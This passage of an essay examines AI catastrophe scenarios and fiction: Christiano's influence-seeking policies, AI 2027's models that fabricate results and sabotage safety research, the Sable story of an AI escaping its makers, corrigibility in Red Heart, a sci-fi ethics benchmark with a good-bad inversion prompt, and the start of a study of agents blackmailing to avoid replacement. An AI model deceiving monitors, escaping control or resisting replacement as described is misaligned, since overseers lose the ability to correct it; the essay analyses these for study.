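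Much depends here on independence. Sotala's three ways for an AI to get free are dangerous only if somebody has built a capable AI whose aims conflict with people's. If developers learned to give AIs the right aims, all three would become much safer together. The table shows how much independence matters for five ten-step stories with the same ending.

| How the five stories are related | Probability that at least one happens |
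|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 0.54 |
| They are independent | 0.43 |
| They share their first five steps | 0.28 |
| They share their first nine steps | 0.13 |
| They are the same story told five times | 0.11 |

The third row is the probability of the shared steps, 0.33, times the probability that at least one of the five endings follows, 0.86. Writers who offer several scenarios should therefore say which steps the scenarios share, or readers may count the same assumption once for each scenario.

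Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can mislead people too. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied 75%. Trump's early successes were evidence that Silver had misjudged the contest, so they should have raised the estimated chance of his passing the later stages.

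The same could be true of an AI story. If the first step has a probability of 0.8 but each later step rises to 0.95 once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of about 0.50. Arbital also warns that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. An advocate can make an outcome look likely by listing many routes to it. Few readers will object to a 5% chance for any single route, but twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance that at least one occurs.

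In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res (2022), thought that survival, rather than ruin, was the story with many steps, because a lot of things have to go right. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Soares put the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He expected people to accuse him of multiplying stages himself, and he conceded that his requirements were correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the others.

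If survival requires ten things to go right, each with probability 0.8, the probability of ruin is 0.89. The same multiplication made ruin look unlikely earlier. The arithmetic can't settle whether disaster or safety requires a long run of special events, which is what Soares and his critics disagree about.

Even without reliable probabilities, comparing several stories can improve a plan. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a remedy for one bad scenario may make another worse. Restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies might keep it from dangerous users but would also concentrate power. In its survey of how people might misuse very powerful AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives each scenario an example story and separate ratings for likelihood and severity. The likelihood ratings are still judgements, but readers can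 dispute them without disputing the story.

### What an invented case can prove

Most fiction is false, and readers know it. In *The Moral Psychology of Fiction*, the philosopher Gregory Currie therefore asked how anyone could learn from fiction, since learning from a novel can't mean believing the false things in it.

Fiction can show that something is possible. The philosopher David Lewis was unsure whether there could be such a thing as a dignified beggar, and thought a story could settle it. If an author portrays one convincingly, the reader learns that a beggar can be dignified, though finding out how many are would require observing real beggars.

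Philosophers have used invented cases to refute long-standing definitions. Many of them used to define knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose you glance at a clock that shows three, and it is three, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief is true and you have a good reason for it, yet most people would say that you don't know the time. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases of this kind, and few philosophers have accepted the definition since. It was supposed to hold in every case, so one possible exception, however rare, was enough to refute it.

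A story can test safety rules by providing a counterexample. "Failed Utopia #4-2" describes an outcome that all 107 precautions fail to prevent, but it gives no reason to put the chance of such an outcome at one in ten rather than one in a billion.

But a rare exception is more worrying in a rule for a powerful machine than in a definition of knowledge. If a machine picked its plans at random, an exception that covered one plan in a billion would hardly matter. A machine that searches for the highest-scoring plan will choose that one if it finds it and no other plan scores higher. How likely that is depends on how the machine searches and what it is trying to achieve, which an author can only invent.

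The philosopher of science John Norton argued that thought experiments are picturesque arguments, and that they can prove only what the same arguments could prove without the picture. His view is disputed, but it suggests that restating a story as an argument can be useful. Without Stephen, the stone cell and the weeping woman, "Failed Utopia #4-2" has three main premises: the AI's goal is to make people as happy as possible, it may not alter their minds, and men and women would be happier apart. It follows that the AI will separate them unless something else forbids it. The third premise is doubtful, which is much easier to notice in a list than in a story where the AI announces it.

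Stories can also make impossible things seem possible. Readers follow time-travel stories without checking whether they are consistent. Loosemore objected to the smiling-faces story on the grounds that the machine in such stories contradicts itself. This was therefore the right kind of objection, even if it failed.

### "Fairytales"

Some critics think the whole field mistakes science fiction for analysis. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and asked what they found implausible in a passage they had read. One complained that there was no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, because doing the same for computer chips would eventually predict transistors so small that they are physically impossible.

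Science fiction's correct predictions do little to show that stories are evidence. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that people remember Arthur C. Clarke predicting communications satellites but forget the stories in which space pirates navigated with slide rules. Avoiding fiction doesn't produce better forecasts either. Another reader observed that people who haven't encountered a hundred different futures tend to imagine the present with superficial changes, such as silver jumpsuits.

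Hibbard, who wrote Singularity stories himself, took the most unusual approach of the critics. In *[Message Contains No Recognizable Symbols]: Reality* (Hibbard, 2010), a system administrator called Laszlo, who writes such stories, asks his friend Bogus for an opinion. Bogus, a drunk who makes his living from internet pornography and fake fan mail, tells him that the stories are "just fairytales".

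Laszlo agrees that his stories are unrealistic, since no human author can describe what happens once machines are far cleverer than people. Bogus accepts this but objects to how the stories portray the human events that come first, which an author could get right. In one story, a hedge fund develops AI in total secrecy and wipes out humanity. In another, a kindly old baseball fan runs a company that sells home robots and offers to support everyone the robots put out of work. Bogus expects a long and nasty political fight over who pays for the unemployed. He also expects one over who can afford a better brain, because the ten richest people in the world might come to speak a language that nobody else has the brain power to understand.

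He has a point about much of the fiction in this field. Lawrence builds Prime Intellect with a company's chips but no government ever gets involved, and the nearly wise fool works alone. *Why We Fight Over Fiction*, a post on Overcoming Bias, suggests that readers dislike worlds where it is hard to judge whether an action is right, so authors avoid large firms and government agencies unless something makes the moral question simple, such as a company whose pollution causes cancer. If that is correct, AI stories will tend to leave out the organisations most likely to build and regulate AI. This is a serious fault in a forecast, but a counterexample to a rule doesn't need to include those organisations, because it concerns what happens once the machine is following the rule.

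Hibbard's story also has a cult leader called the Reverend Bayes, who preaches that AI will destroy everyone, that politics is futile, and that only he can save the world if people send him money. This looks like a dig at Yudkowsky, who was known for teaching Bayes' theorem and whose institute relied on donations. As an argument, it has the weakness Hanson complained about. A reader may think less of Yudkowsky without being given a reason to, and Hibbard can say that the opinion belongs to Bogus.

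### Do AI stories change what people believe?

Field came close to testing this directly. He randomly assigned each expert in his survey one of four readings. One was an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid near-future scenario. Two were warnings about AI or technology in general, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned no catastrophe. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were not statistically significant, and the vivid scenario had much the same effect as the magazine article.

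Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly divided, so the survey could easily have missed a small or moderate effect. The experts Field surveyed also had existing opinions about AI, which few short passages are likely to change.

Members of the public seem easier to persuade. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little or no immediate effect among 815 participants. To check that reading could change anyone's mind in a single session, they gave 97 of the participants a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and those participants' views shifted substantially. However, the articles were warnings rather than stories, and the researchers did not test whether the change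 lasted.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The respondents had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the book. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions, so the survey can't isolate the effect of any story.

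The best evidence about stories comes from studies of other topics. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some participants wrote a short story about their own lives with help from an AI that suggested the next few words. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist after cuts to training grants. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject or used the AI to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

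| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policies, compared with reading the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policies, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

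An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would put the average writer ahead of about 64% of those who read the expert's story. The comparison is imperfect because the expert's story in the first experiment was about a girl whose cancer was cured, so the two groups differed in more than who wrote the story. Still, both stories made the risk feel much closer, but only the one about satellites greatly changed what people wanted done. Critics of fiction often treat these two effects as the same.

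Familiarity with the subject also mattered. In the science-funding experiment, people who knew little about the subject became more supportive by 0.32 standard deviations compared with those who read the expert's story, while people who knew more hardly changed. Newcomers at the Harvard event were also the most likely to raise their estimates. If AI stories work the same way, they will most influence the readers least able to tell a sound mechanism from a merely vivid one. An experimenter could test this by giving one group an argument about AI risk and another group the same argument as a story, then asking both groups how likely the outcome is and which steps it depends on.

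## How did scenarios change once machine learning took off?

In the genie stories, someone gives the machine its goal at the start by wording a wish or programming a law. By the late 2010s the leading AI systems were neural networks. Developers did not write goals into these networks but trained them to score well, and they could not inspect a trained network to find out what its goal was. A believable story about such a system had to explain where its goal came from, why people deployed it, and why they continued after the first signs of trouble.

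### Two stories without a genie

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) shows the change most clearly. He wrote it against the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Its two stories have no characters or dates, and their AI is spread through the whole economy.

The first story is about measurement. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try different arguments and count which ones work, but you have nothing to count if you want to help him work out whether he *should* vote for her. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. Christiano therefore expected a widening gap between how well we can persuade people and how well we can help them find the truth, or between how well we can reduce reported crime and how well we can prevent crime.

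Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and people report 60% of them. A programme that prevents 50 crimes would cut reports by 30, while a more tiresome reporting form that lowers the reporting rate to 40% would cut them by 200. A system trained to minimise the number of reports would therefore choose the form.

For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. But Christiano thought that society would eventually become too complicated for anyone to repair by thinking about it, so people would leave the repairs to more trial and error, with another measurable target. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Advisers would convince well-meaning investors that they were doing good. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Wiener's factory owner could count his unsold bottles, but in this story the system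 has also learned to improve the figures that reach the owner.

Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In his scenario, people would get richer for a time, and he conceded that they could reasonably argue about whether the AIs' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. This makes the scenario more believable but harder to test, because a world heading for this outcome could look for years like one with ordinary bad institutions.

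His second story is about which policies training selects. A policy is a system's way of choosing what to do. Some policies might seek influence for themselves, and these would score well in training because performing well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce them. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and few would match what its makers intended. But training changes a policy gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to scheme.

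Testing for good behaviour may not help. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate policies seek influence, and all ten are clever enough to pass the test. If 5% of the other 990 also pass, or about 50, influence-seekers make up 17% of the policies that pass. If developers then make the test harder, so that all ten influence-seekers still pass but only 0.5% of the others do, or about five, the influence-seekers' share rises to two-thirds. A stricter test lowers that share only if it rejects a larger proportion of the influence-seekers than of the other policies.

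Such systems would behave helpfully as long as doing so benefited them. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few might fail or defect, which would worsen the crisis and set off further failures until people could no longer recover. People could also lose control without violence. For example, a general might give an order and find that the automated army ignored it.

Christiano wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". He used his scenario to illustrate a more general forecast, that things will probably go badly if training routinely produces influence-seekers and people cannot select against them. He also thought that if AI improved fast enough, the same problems would play out inside one laboratory and look more like the stereotypical AI catastrophe.

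### Stories written for correction

In 2021 the research group AI Impacts started a Vignettes Project to make AI scenarios more realistic. Its vignettes were short, concrete stories of how AI development might go. Writers posted drafts that anyone could comment on, and AI Impacts particularly asked for criticism of "departures from realism" so that each draft could gradually improve.

The drafts became part of a larger AI Impacts collection, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, along with mainstream entertainment and other stories about AI's future. Readers can sort it by theme or by type of scenario, such as a government project or a very fast rise in ability. Each story has a rating that combines realism, ease of reading and whether it conveys a useful intuition, though AI Impacts calls the ratings very rough and probably inconsistent. Comments on a draft can help remove a contradiction or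 an impossible date, but not a mistake that the writer and all the commenters share.

The best-known vignette is "What 2026 Looks Like", which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for a workshop in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It covered the next five years one at a time and anticipated models that reason step by step in text, American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Its success is encouraging, but people remember it because it did well, and one good forecast doesn't show that the method usually works.

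Other writers wanted stories to be shorter and less ambitious. In *AI Fables* (2023), a fiction writer posting as Bard asked for tales that people could tell around a fire, each with a brief lesson about AI. Bard disliked propaganda and wanted the fables to convey smaller ideas that readers could use to decide for themselves how worried to be. Stories about djinn and golems already covered literal obedience, so Bard wanted a fable about inner misalignment, where training gives an AI the wrong goal.

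One commenter who had written stories about literal-minded genies later advised against them. The stories had made sense when it seemed that people might control what an AI wanted. But the commenter argued that with deep learning, nobody can give a superintelligence a particular goal, so the stories prepare readers for a situation they will never reach. Another commenter disagreed, because people might still learn to give AIs particular goals and would then need to choose them well. Both could be right, since they disagree about which problem comes first.

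A third commenter supplied a fable from the online novel *Soul Bound*. Tom, a weak genie, hands over a sausage when asked. Dick, who is stronger and malicious, kills the wisher with the sausage. She gets good sausages from him only by asking for whatever would please her most if she understood all the effects, which is close to coherent extrapolated volition. Harry is helpful and stronger still, but he grants one wish for the whole future and will never deviate from it. When she asks him to give everybody meaningful lives, he fills the universe with human orchestras and wipes out the aliens. The last lesson is about seed AI: her friend tells Tom to grow as powerful as Harry, and he does.

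Another person cited a news report about a simulation in which a military drone killed its operator. The Air Force officer who had told the story later explained that it was only a thought experiment, so people had briefly mistaken a fictional scenario for something that had been observed.

### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI after his vignette attracted attention, left in 2024, and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and several times discarded their draft and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

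OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that can do AI research. By early 2026, its Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals it in February, which makes OpenBrain's leaders even less willing to slow down. In March, Agent-3 becomes better at coding than any human, and the company runs 200,000 copies. The pace of algorithmic progress rises only fourfold, because other parts of research become bottlenecks. Since algorithms have historically supplied about half of all AI progress and computing power the other half, overall progress roughly doubles. Each generation helps build the next, and superintelligence arrives within about a year.

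OpenBrain does take precautions. It has a written specification of how its models should behave, and it uses AIs to train other AIs to follow that specification. It tests Agent-3 for honesty and has Agent-2 help people monitor it, because people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. As training continues, researchers catch Agent-3 fabricating results less often. Agent-3 may have learned to be honest or to lie better, and they cannot look inside it to find out which. They patch each fault they notice without knowing whether they have fixed the cause. These events match Christiano's second story, with names and dates added.

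Later models develop their own goals, and researchers find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. Co-author Eli Lifland summarised the two endings in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

If the committee keeps racing, the AI gives its successors its own goals instead of its makers'. It becomes indispensable to the government, and in 2028 robots start building more robots. The United States and China agree to run a joint AI on special chips meant to make it serve both countries. The treaty protects neither country, because both countries' AIs are secretly misaligned. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer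 way of building AI and gets lucky, since it has only a few months to check its work.

The authors considered the racing ending more likely. They also tried to write a good ending for a world in which safety takes longer than two or three months, but couldn't find one they believed. Their failure is useful evidence about their assumptions, particularly about how countries behave, though someone with different assumptions might have succeeded.

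### Critics of the story

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the scenario "Big Tech fan fiction", and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". It is fiction in form, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. But Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy, published their numerical forecasts alongside the story, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

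A more specific complaint was that the scenario moved too fast. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the models behind it before publication and expected superhuman coders to take longer, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that regulation and similar obstacles would slow AI's effect on society in any case.

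The authors partly agreed about speed. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for how fast things might go. According to the AI Futures Project, 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) when the scenario came out, but the authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. The most likely year can differ from the median because a forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, may still think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2030. The project moved this explanation from a footnote to the foreword in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings, which suggests that many readers had taken the title as the forecast.

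Other readers asked why an AI on its way to outwitting humanity would let a committee slow it down. One author had considered this and left the story unchanged, reasoning that such an AI might be brilliant at research but much weaker at office politics, and that the racing ending already shows what happens if it gets its way. This is a fair defence of the racing ending, but it makes the hopeful ending look more fragile.

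Lifland also explained that he and his co-authors tried to get the most important points right and accepted that many details would be wrong. For example, he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals they gave the AI. Always choosing the most likely next event would have made the story wrong in a different way. Suppose a surprising event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chooses the most likely outcome for each month will always leave it out, but it has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.97²⁴) of happening at least once in two years. A realistic story therefore needs some events that were individually unlikely. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few of them, although each one gives critics something to mock.

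### How the predictions have held up

By December 2026, the calendar had reached the last chapter of *AI 2027* before 2027, the year of its dramatic events. The AI Futures Project had graded its own predictions in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which covered the first half of 2026. *MIT Technology Review* published its own check on 9 December, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised.

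| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that by October |
| American rivals 3–9 months behind the leader | They were 0–2 months behind |
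| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of it by August |
| Revenue of $35 billion for OpenBrain in 2026 | Anthropic had nearly reached that by October |
| US stock market up 30% in 2026 | It was not |
| A protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington in late 2026 | None took place, though legislation against data centres did well in the midterm elections |

In February the authors estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story, so ten months of plot would take about fifteen months of real time. Most of the descriptive predictions seemed to be on schedule, though some had been easy, such as the section on how companies write specifications for their models, which was already true when it appeared. The authors also found an error in a graph they had published. The length of coding tasks that AIs could complete was growing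 at 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the underlying model. In August they put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They said their biggest error was their prediction about public attention to AI, but suspected that they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up research. One author explained in an exchange with the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began, and less because they had misjudged the rate of change.

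Outsiders reached similar verdicts. In April 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and nine as not yet testable. *MIT Technology Review* found the scenario broadly right about revenue, spending on data centres, electricity use, coding and hacking, but poor at predicting how society would respond. The economic commentator James Pethokoukis made the same distinction, noting that the promised gains in productivity had not appeared.

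The forecasts behind *AI 2027* slipped later during 2025, then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By December he thought that core abilities were ahead of the scenario, and cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. However, METR relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic, much of which was redacted or came from employees' guesses.

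Even if *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast, most other forecasts were too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world affairs, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. An author who chose later dates in 2025 to avoid ridicule would have been less accurate.

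These results support the early chapters and extrapolating trends in computing and coding, but they are much weaker evidence for the ending. A company can reach $35 billion in revenue whether or not its AI secretly has other goals, and the events that would make the story a catastrophe are still in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, which *MIT Technology Review* cited, gives a 26% chance of an unusually fast year driven by automated research before the end of 2027, but only a 6% chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

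### Sable, a story without dates

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares in September 2025, includes a fictional scenario in which a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in a form that isn't English, and becomes more capable when it runs on more chips at once. Galvanic sets it to work overnight on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis. The assignment gives Sable time to think, but its goals have little to do with mathematics, unlike in Minsky's old story, where the AI destroys the world to solve such a problem.

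Training has left Sable with odd preferences that nobody chose, and it realizes it can satisfy them better if its makers don't control it. Galvanic, the company that trained it, watches for warning signs but can't fully understand its reasoning. Training has taught Sable how to behave without changing enough of what it wants. Copies of Sable escape, make money and recruit people to help them. Sable designs a disease that then spreads around the world and causes cancers. People need AI to find treatments and replace lost workers, so they give it more computing power and more control. Sable eventually becomes a superintelligence, and humanity dies out.

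Nobody asks Sable for the wrong thing, so the scenario is much closer to what Yudkowsky says he meant by the paperclip maximiser than the usual version is.

The least convincing part of the Sable story is the jump in ability. An invented technical advance makes Sable dangerous almost overnight, before its makers have learned from weaker models with similar faults. OpenBrain at least gets several warnings and argues about them. If AI improves more gradually, developers may catch these faults in a less capable model first, and the story gives little reason to think they would not.

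Yudkowsky and Soares answer criticism of the details by comparing the contest to chess, where you can predict that a far stronger player will win but not which moves they will make. They present Sable as one possible route and expect the real one to be stranger. The comparison is sound if the AI is far stronger and playing against you. Critics reject those claims, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to establish them outside the story, with the book's arguments about training.

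### What do dates add?

The Sable scenario gives no dates, so the absence of anything like it by 2030 would not prove it wrong. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did give dates, which made it possible to check their predictions within months. The check showed that they had been better at predicting AI models than at predicting governments, markets and protesters, a specific lesson that a parable could not have provided. Dates also force a writer to decide whether there is enough time for a treaty or a safety test, which is how the group discovered that they could not write a robust happy ending.

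But these scenarios describe a long chain of events, which is less probable than any single event in it, even though the detail makes it more persuasive. Many people also remember only the year. If no superintelligence appears in 2027, some of them will dismiss the mechanism along with the date, just as readers who scoff at the paperclip example dismiss the whole danger.

A story is also harder to revise than a spreadsheet. Lifland said that the authors could easily adjust figures for computing power late in the project, but that moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved later by the time of publication, but the story kept its original timeline.

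Grading by pace can also be too forgiving. It makes sense for a coding score that is rising more slowly than expected, because the score will probably still reach the predicted level. But China's consolidation of its AI companies might be late or might never happen. If it never happens, the world has diverged from the scenario, and a change of pace won't fix that. The authors do check for divergence before they calculate a speed, but it is much harder to judge than speed is to calculate.

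A forecast of a race might also encourage one, by persuading each side that the other will not stop. The authors insisted that they were not recommending what they described and that they hoped it would not happen. They published "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, so their work has at least reached people who could try to prevent the ending it describes. The forecast may soon become harder to check, because most of the decisive events in the story happen out of public view, and *MIT Technology Review* suggested that companies might stop releasing their best models if these became more valuable for internal use.

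### *Red Heart* and the AI that accepts correction

Max Harms's novel *Red Heart* (2025) returns to the older practice of testing a particular proposal, in this case his own. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes that builders should make an AI corrigible, meaning that it helps people to correct, redirect or switch it off, and should give it no other basic goal.

Earlier researchers hoped to add corrigibility to an AI's other aims, but any other aim gives the AI the reason Bostrom described for resisting correction. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) proposed giving an AI the overriding objective of empowering chosen people, its principals, to guide and control it. Such an AI would have no separate goal to protect. It would preserve itself only to the extent that this helped its principals stay in control, and resisting their order to shut down would defeat its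 purpose.

The novel is a spy thriller about a Chinese AI project. Bayesian Investor's review, *Red Heart* (2025), compares it to the early James Bond films and describes its world as only slightly different from the real one of 2025. The reviewer thought it gave a decent picture of how corrigibility would work if people implemented it well, but not enough detail to replace technical writing. The story can therefore concentrate on whom the AI should obey, a question that would remain after engineers had made it corrigible.

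Corrigibility is hard even with two principals. If one orders the AI to stop and the other orders it to continue, it must take control away from one of them. Letting a larger group vote doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide who belongs to the group and what happens when it splits. An AI with a single principal can be perfectly corrigible, but everyone else then depends on that person's character. According to Bayesian Investor's review, the novel suggests, without much justification, that humanity may have to give up on letting large numbers of people influence the leading AI. The reviewer found this part frustratingly brief, though it matters most to people who are not principals. Leitl's objection to the Sysop applies here too, since a machine that obeys its principals perfectly would also enforce their mistakes.

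Harms does not treat the novel as proof that his proposal works. He largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that disaster is the default, and Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* introduced him as someone who sees corrigibility as the most plausible way to build a superintelligence without losing control. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he pointed out how little the proposal had been tested. Rob Wiblin's summary says that essentially no empirical work had followed the theory, with no benchmarks or training runs. A novelist can make an AI corrigible just by saying that it is, so the novel doesn't show whether anyone could train one, and Harms was asking for collaborators to find out.

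## What happens when AI models are tested and trained on stories about AI?

Researchers can put a real language model into an invented situation and see what it does, whereas a character in a novel does whatever the author writes. They have also begun to ask whether models are affected by the stories in their training text, which includes a century of fiction about machines that turn on their makers.

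### Science fiction as an exam

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, turned the decisions of fictional robots and AIs into an ethics test. They asked a language model to list science fiction in which a machine makes a good or bad decision, and ended up with 824 works, including films, television series, novels and 95 scientific books. For each decision, the model described the situation, what the machine did and several alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers. One question puts the model being tested in the place of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has just killed one astronaut while the other is outside asking to come back in. The answers range from opening the airlock and explaining the mission to refusing and cutting off contact.

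The model wrote this from memory and got some details wrong. It wrote that Skynet, the military AI in *The Terminator*, planned a nuclear strike to protect the planet, but in the film Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues thought such mistakes hardly mattered, because the altered dilemma was just as hard.

The model also wrote more than 13,000 rules that would have prevented the bad decisions. The researchers combined these into constitutions, written sets of principles that they put in a model's prompt. In one method, a program considers the rules one at a time. It discards a rule if the model flags an ethical problem with it, and if two rules overlap, it keeps the more important one. When the researchers used this method to build a list of 128 rules, it accepted only about 6% of the candidates.

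They then had the model list the ethical problems with each rule and rewrite it, up to ten times. One rule, generated from *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", prohibited starting violence "unless in immediate self-defense". The model identified this exception as a loophole and changed the rule to forbid self-defence that might harm a human. This automates the patching step of a counterexample test, though the model can patch only the problems it finds.

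Three people marked 264 answers to 51 questions as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The questions came from six works: *2001*, *R.U.R.*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E*, Asimov's "Runaround" and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three people agreed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the same answers, with various constitutions in its prompt.

| Rules in the prompt | Agreement with the three people | Agreement under the adversarial prompt |
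|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| The Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The machines in the original stories did what the three people wanted only 21.2% of the time.

The adversarial prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. Sermanet and colleagues think that specific rules resist this prompt better. A model can check whether a robot has left a fenced area without knowing what is good, but "Do what is best for humanity" depends on the idea that the prompt reverses. The most resistant constitution has more than 309,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, so few people would read all of it. The 95.8% and 92.3% scores came from different constitutions.

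### What 95.8% agreement means

A score of 95.8% is 181 answers out of 189. The original Three Laws scored 172, so amending them gained nine answers. The researchers tested 182 constitutions, so the best score is probably partly due to luck. They also left out the answers on which people disagreed, which are likely to be the hardest.

The rules explain only part of the rise from 79.4%, because the researchers also changed the question. They asked the model whether an answer was desirable when it had no constitution, and whether the answer violated the constitution when it had one, which is usually easier to judge. The model also knew these famous stories, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones. Three people are a small sample, though nearly everyone would agree with them about launching a nuclear strike.

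The model also only labelled proposed actions in the exam and never had to act itself. In one question, which cast it as a paperclip maximiser, it approved of stopping to ask its makers for clarification. Sermanet and colleagues concluded that the paperclip story was unlikely, because a machine with broad abilities would have the common sense to understand its instructions. Hibbard gave Yudkowsky much the same answer in 2006. Neither argument accounts for the possibility that a model may recognise what people want and still not act on it.

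### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study in which models could take actions. It examined what the company called agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent deliberately does something harmful to achieve its goal or avoid replacement. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the study, the researchers tested 16 models from several developers.

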